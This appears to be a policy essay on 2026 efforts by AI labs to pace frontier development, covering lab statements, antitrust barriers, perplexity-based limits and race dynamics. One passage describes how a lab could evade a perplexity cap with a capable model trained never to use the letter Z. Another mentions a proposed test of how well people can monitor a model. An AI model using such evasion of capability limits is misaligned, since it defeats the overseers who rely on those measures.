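The labs' public positions have moved closer together. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 lab employees, including John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research.

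Amodei then called for a slower pace himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay in which he promised access for evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Demis Hassabis was more cautious and the White House pushed back, according to a hostile commentary, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). When Pachocki explained why OpenAI was publishing its perplexity figures, he linked to Amodei's essay. This is one of the few traceable cases where one lab's position on safety seems to have influenced what another lab did.

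American antitrust law discourages the labs from turning this agreement into a contract. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes a joint pause among the useful ways that labs could cooperate, but competitors that agree to hold back a product resemble a cartel limiting its output. A safety motive may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public.

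Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Congress could create an exemption, or regulators could issue guidance. Meanwhile, a lab can slow down or publish its own figures without an agreement, which may be one reason both companies acted alone in November. Legislation would also avoid the problem, because a government-imposed limit is not a private agreement.

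The labs would also have to agree on what to limit. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because labs could cheat (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). For example, a lab could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

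Publishing the figures could make the race worse. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a lab that learns it is only just behind has more reason to cut corners. But labs can't verify a shared limit without some information of this kind. Publishing therefore helps only if the benefit of making an agreement possible outweighs the added temptation to cut corners to catch up.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers prove their safeguards work before their systems exceed human abilities by more than an agreed amount. The first test would measure how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the website ai-today. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass the test.

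Which lab has to slow down most will depend on those details. Zarkesh suspects OpenAI may favour perplexity because that measure suits its competitive position. Karpf makes a similar point about Anthropic, which was already winning when Amodei proposed a slower race. He also objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. If every lab slowed by the same proportion, the leader would keep its place. A lab that has gathered many of the best researchers can therefore gain from a slowdown even if its leaders want one for the right reasons, and its competitors have reason to ask for an outside referee.
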